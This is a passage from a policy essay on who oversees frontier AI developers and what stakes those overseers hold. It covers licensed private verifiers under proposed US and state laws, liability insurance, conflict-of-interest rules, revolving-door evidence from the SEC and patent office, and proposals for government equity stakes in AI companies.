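The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, first circulated the idea of licensed private regulators in 2019, calling it "regulatory markets". In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that legislatures cannot write technical rules fast enough, and that industry bodies that write their own rules make choices about public values without answering to the public. In their model, the government sets targets, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars or a limit on how often a bank approves fraudulent payments.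 Companies must buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, and the regulators compete to find better ways of meeting the targets.

A government could grade these regulators by counting crashes and frauds, but catastrophes are too rare to count in this way.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made the scheme voluntary and would reward developers that joined with protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI models. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned this into model legislation and sponsored a California bill, SB 813. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as law from 9 September. In July, Weil (2026) had written in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bill had failed. The version Weil described would have shielded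 developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the bill that passed requires the state to set up a system for qualifying and designating verifiers.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and developers can choose whether to use one. A developer that uses one can show the verifier's approval to a court if someone sues over an injury or property damage that the verification covered, but it cannot use the approval as a defence against the state.

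The most ambitious proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and that Congress has not passed it. The July text is still worth examining because it details the verifiers' duties and incentives.

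### Who hires, who pays and who can revoke

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of private overseer. A developer that has spent at least $1bn on AI and earned more than $50m over three years must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer that has spent at least $10bn and earned more than $5bn must also hire a licensed verifier, which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

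They are good enough under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier therefore has to estimate net benefit, which does not appear in any company's accounts.

| | Annual auditor, FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier, FRONTIER Act | Verifier, Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The developer | The developer, from the licensed organisations | The developer, from up to five approved organisations |
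| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result | The bill does not say | The act does not say |
| Which ties are barred? | Any financial interest of either party in the other | Commerce Department rules would decide; applicants must show independence from the AI industry | Applicants propose their own conflict-of-interest policies |
| Who can revoke its licence? | It has no licence | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The state's Commissioner of Consumer Protection |

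The bill bans financial ties for the annual auditor but leaves the verifier's ties to later regulations, although the verifier's job requires far more judgment than the auditor's, which is fairly mechanical. The regulations could copy the ban, but they would also have to specify whether a commercial partnership, like the one between Accenture and Anthropic, counts as a financial interest.

A verifier could not block a release. It would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary would receive the report when the developer did, so the developer could not ask for changes to a finished report before the government saw it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The developer could redact the public version for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but officials could read the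 full text and review redactions that looked too broad, a government check that METR does not have at Anthropic.

The verifier would risk its licence but be largely shielded from damages. It could lose the licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if it had been careless, unless the victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

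The largest companies have also promised to hire auditors without waiting for a statute. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by 31 December. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing their auditors before those standards are settled.

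### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of licensing argue first that the government lacks expertise. Few officials can assess whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with cyberattacks, and people who can do so usually earn much more in industry. A private verifier could pay them industry wages. The FRONTIER Act would also let verifiers bring in specialist subcontractors, which should help with subjects such as virology.

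Supporters also favour private verifiers for their speed. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Applicants would have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. These requirements directly address competence, which people tend to neglect when they argue about stakes.

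Supporters also expect competition to improve the methods. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which the company that builds a system, the organisation that tests it and the government that sets the standard are separate, and in which the government can remove a verifier whose work proves unreliable. Separating the party that proposes a release from the party that checks it is consistent with Fama and Jensen's argument.

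### Verifiers compete for the developers' custom

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks competition will make verifiers less strict, because developers can shop around for a lenient one.

This could happen even if every verifier were honest. Suppose five organisations sincerely disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If developers hire the two most lenient and the other three run out of money, the market has selected for leniency. Connecticut's pilot is especially vulnerable to this because each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. The department can reject a definition it finds too loose, but it may still approve five different thresholds and let developers choose among them.

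The threat of losing its licence discourages a verifier from being lenient, though perhaps not enough. Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay $20m a year, and a harsh report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave. The harsh report then costs the verifier an expected $10m a year. Losing its licence would cost all $80m, so the verifier is better off being harsh only if leniency raises the chance of revocation by more than 12.5 percentage points. If only a disaster would expose the lenient report, and the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, the verifier does better by being lenient.

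The government could raise the odds of exposure by checking the verifiers' work, but Weil objects that this would take expertise that the government lacks, which was the reason for hiring them. That would be a strong objection if the government had to redo every assessment itself, but a regulator can learn a lot from re-checking a sample, as in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. That power could be the bill's most useful safeguard, provided the developer does not choose who carries out the second assessment.

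### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agencies that rate it, and many people blamed this arrangement for the high grades that agencies gave to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis alone can't prove that the arrangement was to blame, because agencies also used poor models and shared a general optimism about house prices.

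An earlier change provides a cleaner test. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. Moody's is a useful benchmark because both agencies' ratings should have risen if the bonds had become safer.

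While investors were paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. We can't tell from the study which level was more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before. But its ratings rose only for bonds with larger expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or with weaker credit, where the issuer had more need of leniency. If S&P had simply been correcting its earlier harshness, the increase would not obviously have been limited to those bonds.

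The agencies' traditional defence is that they depend on their reputation. Investors value a rating only if they trust it, so an agency that sells one flattering grade risks all its future fees. In "Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation" (2003), Federal Reserve economists Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison examined about 2,000 rating changes for signs that agencies delayed bad news to protect their clients, and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more. Both studies could be right, because an issuer has most leverage when choosing who will rate a new bond, and less once the rating is public and investors are watching it.

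Competition seems to weaken the protection that reputation offers. In "How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?" (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. A good reputation is worth less to an agency when competition reduces the profits it can earn from that reputation. This is a problem for supporters of licensed verifiers, who rely on competition to raise quality.

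Reputation will probably discipline AI verifiers even less than it does credit rating agencies. Bonds default often enough for investors to compare an agency's ratings with what happened, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to compile a similar record. Investors also have a reason to keep track, because they lose money when they rely on a bad rating. But most people an AI disaster might harm will never have heard of the verifier.

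### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimate that a top company would pay about $10m to $50m. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

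The fund's weak point is that contributions would be voluntary. If four companies each paid $50m, one that disliked its assessment could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, to set up the fund, which would give the companies influence over the rules from the start. A compulsory levy would solve the first problem. The FRONTIER Act already makes developers pay fees to cover the cost of their registration, and Congress could extend those fees to cover the verifiers' bills.

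As in Gujarat, someone other than the developer should also choose the verifier. If the Under Secretary assigned verifiers at random, they could no longer win business by being lenient, even if only three were licensed. A developer might get a verifier with little experience of its kind of system, but officials could reduce that risk by drawing only from verifiers qualified for the job.

Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, as British rules require of listed companies' auditors. Rotation limits friendships between assessors and developers, and a new verifier will probably look hard at what the old one missed. But rotation alone could make shopping worse, since every change gives the developer another chance to pick someone lenient. It works better if someone other than the developer assigns the verifier and the developer can't cut the verifier's term short.

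*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a longer list of independence rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper is more cautious about payment, saying only that alternatives to fees from the audited company "should also be urgently explored".

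The disclosure rule would apply to the reformers too. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, runs an institute that promotes AI auditing. Fortune (2026) reported that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and that it has taken donations from current and former non-executive employees of leading AI developers. METR refuses money from such employees. The paper's many co-authors include Ball, Weil, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though according to the paper they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

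None of these remedies gives the verifier a reason to work hard. A regulator could re-check the verifier's work and pay it for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or make it bear the consequences of its mistakes.

### Giving the overseer something to lose

Weil would make AI developers carry liability insurance, much as most American drivers must. The insurer would then do the verifier's job. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, so an insurer would feel pressure to charge less than its rivals. This arrangement is tolerable because an insurer that won business by ignoring a danger would later have to pay the claims.

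Suppose an AI company has $1bn of cover, and there is a 2% chance each year that thieves will steal its model and use it to do $1bn of damage. The insurer expects to pay $20m a year. Better security would cost $5m a year and halve that chance, so the insurer could cut the premium by $10m if the company installed it. The company would then save $5m a year, and other people would be safer. The insurer could also refuse cover without the security, and it would want to check that the system stayed switched on.

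Weil would have insurers reassess the risk whenever a developer made a major change, such as starting a large new training run or publicly releasing a model's weights. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums, giving them a reason to grant evaluators access. The insurer could hire the same specialists a licensed verifier would, or hire the verifier itself, which would then answer to a client that wants to learn of problems early.

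Insurers have funded safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment could cause fires. Car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash tests. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests, and this client-pays model seems to work. Weil's explanation is that people who buy a toaster want a reliable safety mark because the toaster could electrocute them. But much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

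Weil seems too optimistic in arguing that the government would need no special knowledge of AI because it would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and make sure that insurers could pay. Officials would need some idea of what could go wrong to choose between a $1bn minimum and a $50bn one. They would also need to know how many of an insurer's policies one bad model could trigger at once to judge whether the insurer could pay.

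### Where insurance runs out

An insurer cares about a disaster only up to the amount it might have to pay. Suppose the company with $1bn of cover also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm. The expected harm is $100m a year, but the insurer's share is only $1m. A safeguard that cost $5m and halved the chance would save the public an average of $50m a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the premium would give the company almost no reason to buy it.

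Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. But he argues that the same precautions often reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. For example, better security stops small thefts as well as catastrophic ones. This is less true of an expensive test for whether a model can help design a pathogen, which might prevent hardly any ordinary claims.

Insurers also need data to set prices. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies nine criteria that insurers have long used to decide whether they can cover a risk. Generative AI fails three outright: nobody can put a limit on the largest loss, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see how their customers use and control AI. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear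 reactors before either had a record of losses. For reactors, however, they covered only a small part of the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers provided $60m of cover per reactor and the federal government promised another $500m.

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. A few specialists do sell AI cover and ask about a customer's safeguards first, but they cover at most $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover in total, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5bn legal settlement out of its own funds.

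AI losses may arrive together, which is one reason for caution. House fires are mostly independent, so an insurer that covers 10,000 houses can predict its claims fairly well. If 10,000 businesses rely on the same model and it fails, they may all claim in the same week.

If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, insurers could halt AI development by staying out of the market. Weil says the system is working if a company has to change course because it can't afford its premium. That makes sense when the premium is high because the insurer has found a danger, but much less when no insurer has assessed the model, since a refusal to quote then gives no information about its safety. Insurers also answer to their shareholders rather than the public, as CSIS points out.

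Even an insurer that stays in the market may pay less in claims without reducing harm. In a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of the AI Underwriting Company asks whether insurers will spread good practice or just help their customers avoid liability. Cyber insurance gives some reason to worry. In "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity", Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers handling data breaches often discouraged investigators from putting their findings in writing, in case the documents came out in court. That may reduce what a company and its insurer pay, but it makes the next breach harder to prevent. According to CSIS, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

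CSIS would use licensed verifiers to supply the information that insurers lack, alongside a federal database of AI incidents. Combining verifiers and insurers in this way may be the best use of both, because the verifier would bring technical skill and the insurer would have a financial reason to reject a flattering report. The arrangement would work for losses that insurers can afford, if the verifier's immunity were removed or narrowed so that the verifier shared some of the cost of a false report. Weil would likewise make insurers disclose their risk assessments and pay for false ones.

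Someone else would have to pay for larger losses. Weil suggests charging every leading developer a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as the nuclear industry does after a reactor accident. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals, and some would have the expertise to notice a problem. But they would also have an excuse to share commercial secrets or accuse one another falsely. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme, in which developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain size. A developer would pay before anything went wrong, even if the eventual loss would bankrupt it. But someone would have to price the risk of a catastrophe without private insurers' bids as a guide, and the government would need enough expertise to know whether the price was reasonable.

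## Government regulators with no stake in the companies

The people who license verifiers or set the minimum cover for insurers will usually be government officials on fixed salaries. Most rich countries also try to stop such officials from profiting from their decisions. These officials have control rights but no payoff rights, and governments were using this arrangement long before anyone oversaw AI.

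### How American law removes a stake

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009), makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects the official's own finances. Recommending, investigating and giving advice all count as taking part, so an official can break the law without making the final decision. The law also covers matters that affect the finances of the official's spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer, or of any company with which the official is negotiating about a job. A federal official in talks with Anthropic, as the METR employee was, would have had to leave the assessment. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison.

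Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), officials must step aside from any matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. In an ethics agreement on the office's website, for example, the US chief technology officer promises to stay out of such matters. Stepping aside is practical for someone with one or two conflicting holdings, but the head of an AI agency who owned shares in a leading developer would have to step aside from much of the job.

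Officials can instead sell their shares, and federal law lets them postpone the capital gains tax on assets they sell to avoid a conflict of interest. Listed shares are easy to sell, but a researcher who leaves a private AI company may need its permission to sell, and may forfeit unvested shares.

A waiver lets the official keep the asset and do the work. For most officials, whoever appointed them must find in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to affect their integrity. For members of advisory committees, the appointing official can instead certify that the need for their services outweighs the conflict, even if the stake might affect their integrity.

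Ethics rules let the person granting a waiver compare the holding with the official's total wealth, so a rich official can be allowed to keep a larger holding than a less wealthy one. An official with a $1bn fortune might keep $10m of a company's shares because they are only 1% of it, while a civil servant with $100,000 in the same company might have to sell because it was most of her savings. If a decision doubled the share price, the billionaire would gain a hundred times as much as the civil servant would have.

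Former employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American stock markets, may never represent a client on a matter they worked on substantially while there. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, from the watchdog group POGO, describes a one-year "cooling off" period during which former senior officials cannot appear before the agency for any client, though they can still advise clients behind the scenes. This makes them less useful to an employer for a while, but officials still at the agency can hope to be hired later.

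### Overseers in London, Washington and Brussels

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Both have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has legal powers over the companies under the EU's AI Act of 2024. A panel of outside scientists advises the Office.

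| Overseer | What can it do? | Which ties do the rules restrict? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement, publish findings and advise ministers | Civil servants must declare relevant interests and follow instructions on managing them |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models by agreement and advise the rest of government | Section 208 applies to its employees |
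| EU AI Office | Demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines | Staff may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence |
| EU scientific panel | Alert the AI Office to a dangerous model | Experts must be independent of any AI provider and publish their interests |

Only the European body can force a company to do something, so the rules in London and Washington take payoff rights away from people who have few control rights.

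Article 68 of the AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to have expertise and independence from "any provider" of AI systems. Read strictly, that would exclude a professor who consults for a small start-up as well as one who works for a leading developer. The rule is clear but excludes some experts, whereas the American waiver for advisory committees keeps more experts available under a less clear rule.

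Rules on taking a new job after leaving are looser. British civil servants may need approval for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid or attach conditions to a former official's new job during a similar period. Neither routinely bans evaluators from joining an AI company, and a ban would make it harder to hire evaluators.

### Waivers for White House advisers

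David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200m in crypto holdings, at least $85m of it his own. He received a waiver for his remaining crypto interests in March 2025 and another for AI in June, according to Connie Loizos's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (2025).

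The second waiver covered many investments. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, a December 2025 NPR story carried by The Public's Radio, reported that Sacks had sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. He had just helped shape an executive order against state AI laws, and OpenAI, Google and a large venture capital firm had lobbied for the order. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the ethics office had found no conflict among his firm's investments.

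Sacks could have lost money overall by joining the government and still had a stake in each decision he made in office. His completed sales were a sunk cost, but the 400 investments could still rise or fall with policy. That doesn't show that the stake changed his advice, because he might have favoured light regulation anyway, as technology investors often do. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposes Sacks on AI, told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts of interest.

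Outsiders had trouble checking the waivers. In a May 2025 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that nobody could verify the facts in the crypto waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public. A second letter, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) and signed by seven other members of Congress, questioned his status as a "special government employee". Such employees may take private pay while they serve but are expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. The letter was sent on the 167th business day of the administration. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

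The president's science council has similar ties. The American Institute of Physics reported that the council's first members in 2026 included the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Dell but only one university scientist. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* put the combined wealth of five of them at $874bn. The council can advise but not approve or block, and few people know more about building AI than its members. But they could more easily mistake the sector's interests for the country's than advisers from universities or rival industries could.

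Section 208 does not apply to the president, so the rules are stricter for a civil servant who tests a model than for the president, who can overrule everyone else. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) relayed a *Washington Post* report that Trump's family business had become increasingly intertwined with the AI boom, that he had no blind trust, and that he continued to trade stocks while in office.

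Disclosure at least lets outsiders examine officials' financial ties. In *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties Between Trump Officials*, Johnson, Roberts and Shaw (2026) published nearly 3,200 financial records covering more than 1,500 appointees. At least a dozen of these officials had declined to name their former clients.

### The next employer

Officials may hope to work later for the companies they regulate, and ethics forms don't record that hope. Economists have two theories about how it affects enforcement. In one, companies hire former regulators for their skill, so ambitious officials work hard and enforce the rules strictly to show it. In the other, companies hire them for their contacts or as a reward, so officials go easy on possible future employers.

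deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, tested these theories on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

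The SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. For each additional case in the sample that a lawyer's future employer had defended, damages were on average 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the chief executive was 7.4% more likely to face charges. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest.

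Some outcomes, however, were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also had no data on suspects whom the SEC investigated but never charged, and quietly dropping a case would be the easiest favour to do. They looked for indirect signs of this and found none. POGO doubts that statistics like these can measure the subtler effects.

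US patent examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave to join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared how the same examiner treated different firms, using about a million applications. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. At the low end of that range, the chance of a grant rose from about 67% to 76%.

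Several results suggest that examiners did not favour their future employers simply because they liked firms that filed good applications. The office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work, and the leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left favoured firms near the university where they had studied, which they had chosen before they examined any patents. Examiners who stayed at the office did not favour firms near their university. Later inventors cited the patents that went to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that some of those patents should not have been granted.

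The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An SEC trial lawyer argues in public against skilled opponents, so a defence firm can see who is good at it, and the firm's client, not the firm, pays the damages. A patent examiner's skill is harder to see, but the law firm knows who granted its application because the examiner's name is on the cover sheet. A supervisor has to approve the decision but usually just signs it. The SEC study also measured how tough lawyers were on average, so it could miss a lawyer who was usually tough but did one future employer a favour.

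*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the earlier research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) concludes that the effects of the revolving door can differ between agencies.

Government AI evaluators do both kinds of work. A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards has shown a skill that every developer wants, so the hope of an industry job should make testers search more thoroughly. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is more like granting a patent, because a favourable decision pleases the company and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was right. There are also so few leading developers that a tester may be overseeing every company she would like to work for.

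### Experts with ties to the industry

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs, and has often let experts with financial ties to drug companies take part. In "Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees" (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

The odds of voting for the drug were 1.49 times as high among members with ties only to the company that made it as among members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with ties only to its maker would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise the 50% chance to 83%. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

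These are correlations. A company may invite experts onto its board because they already admire its drugs, in which case removing the tie would not change their votes. The result for members with several ties still suggests that an agency can use well-connected experts if their ties give them conflicting incentives.

That works less well for AI rules that affect every developer. A scientist who consults for both OpenAI and Google has no reason to favour one over the other, but may still oppose a safety test that would delay both. The EU panel's ban on ties to any provider avoids this problem but loses some expertise. A sensible compromise would let experts with several ties help design tests and answer technical questions, and leave the final judgment to people with no ties.

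### What bank examiners can teach

When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners see confidential records and talk to staff but work for the government, which makes the comparison attractive. The best study of their consistency suggests that working for the government does not by itself make examiners consistent.

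In "Inconsistent Regulators" (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied American banks with state charters. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks, usually at intervals of 12 or 18 months set in advance by rule. Both rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on the same criteria. The researchers could therefore compare state and federal ratings of the same bank, without worrying that federal examiners had been sent to worse banks.

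Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, presumably because those examiners made them recognise losses. Leniency also seemed harmful, since banks failed at higher rates in states whose examiners were softer relative to federal ones.

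The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were trying to get jobs. They seem to have given more weight to the local economy, where a harsh rating might reduce lending, and differences in resources explained a little more of their leniency. So an overseer with no personal payoff can still be lenient out of concern for the people a strict decision would hurt.

The study covers visiting examiners and mostly smaller banks, so it offers little direct evidence about examiners who work alongside the staff of one large institution. David Beim, a Columbia professor, led a more relevant review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009. It found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and, as a result, followed up on problems less forcefully.

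METR has less power than a bank examiner. An examiner can demand records, and a poor rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and block its expansion. METR can only publish, and its host can end its access. But METR's position may be stronger in one respect, because it has no duty to protect an economy that depends on its host.

Alternation may be the most useful feature to copy. Two agencies with different loyalties could take turns assessing the same developer, or the American and British institutes could do so by agreement. A persistent gap between their assessments would not by itself show which was right, but it would be a reason to investigate. Agarwal and colleagues could not have detected the leniency they found if there had been only one evaluator.

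### What a government itself can gain

A government can have a stake even when none of its officials do. Some regulators depend on fees from the companies they oversee. This is a problem only if a company can avoid the fee or choose a different regulator, and American banks could do both. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. A Senate investigation later found that Washington Mutual had supplied 12% to 15% of that office's revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. An AI regulator that depended on fees from four or five developers could face the same pressure to be lenient if those developers could move their legal home to another country.

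Taxes give governments a broader stake. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so the Treasury already gains when AI companies profit. This rarely worries anyone, because the money goes into a general budget rather than to the inspector's agency.

Strategic rivalry between countries is harder to keep out of regulators' decisions. The companies that lobbied for the order against state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would help China. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute in June 2025, it told the new center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The British institute's parent department has to attract AI investment as well as oversee AI safety. Even if staff at both bodies own no shares in AI companies, they may work for ministers who want their own country's companies to beat foreign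 competitors.

### Should governments own shares in AI companies?

In 2026 several American politicians and executives proposed giving the government a direct stake in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Trump had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates. OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was not taking part. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that Altman was suggesting each leading company give the government a 5% stake. Senator Bernie Sanders was also interested, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

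According to Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, Sanders wants a one-time tax that would move half the equity in US-based AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund. The fund would hold both payoff rights and control rights, because it would share the profits and could veto decisions about the technology.

The main argument for public shares is fairness. If AI makes a few companies extremely rich, public shares would spread some of that wealth. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". A public owner also has an advantage as an overseer because it answers to many of the people an accident would hurt, which gives it a reason to count losses that a private shareholder would ignore.

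The main argument against a government stake is that a regulator would have to act against its own investment. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this conflict. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a safety order cuts its value by 10%. A fund with a 5% stake would lose $5bn on paper, and newspapers would report the loss that evening. The lost tax revenue might be larger in the long run, but it would take longer to notice. If the government held shares in only some companies, it would also have a reason to favour them over their rivals.

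A large enough stake could change a decision even for a government that cares about its citizens. In the earlier example, a release would earn $1bn and cause $2bn of expected harm. If 80% of that harm fell abroad, expected harm at home would be $400m. The Treasury would collect $210m in tax, so a government weighing only its own revenue against harm to its own citizens would block the release. If it also owned half the company, it would receive another $395m, for a total of $605m, and would allow the release.

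Some evidence suggests that governments are more lenient with organisations they own. "When Governments Regulate Governments" (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and were less likely to be penalised when they did. But most belonged to local governments that ran them directly, which is a much closer tie than owning 5% of a company's shares.

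A government can also hold one right without the other. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a payoff but little control. Two months earlier it had accepted a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters but gives it no claim on profits. For AI safety, the golden share is the better model. A government that wants a share of the profits as well could put non-voting shares in a fund whose managers have no contact with the regulator. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, so it seldom owns companies that its own government regulates.

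*Jacobin* reports that some people who like the idea of social ownership worry that a large public stake may not produce the results its supporters want, given how much political power the very rich have in America. The same worry applies to golden shares and ordinary regulation, since both depend on officials whom the very rich may influence.

### What a regulator can pay

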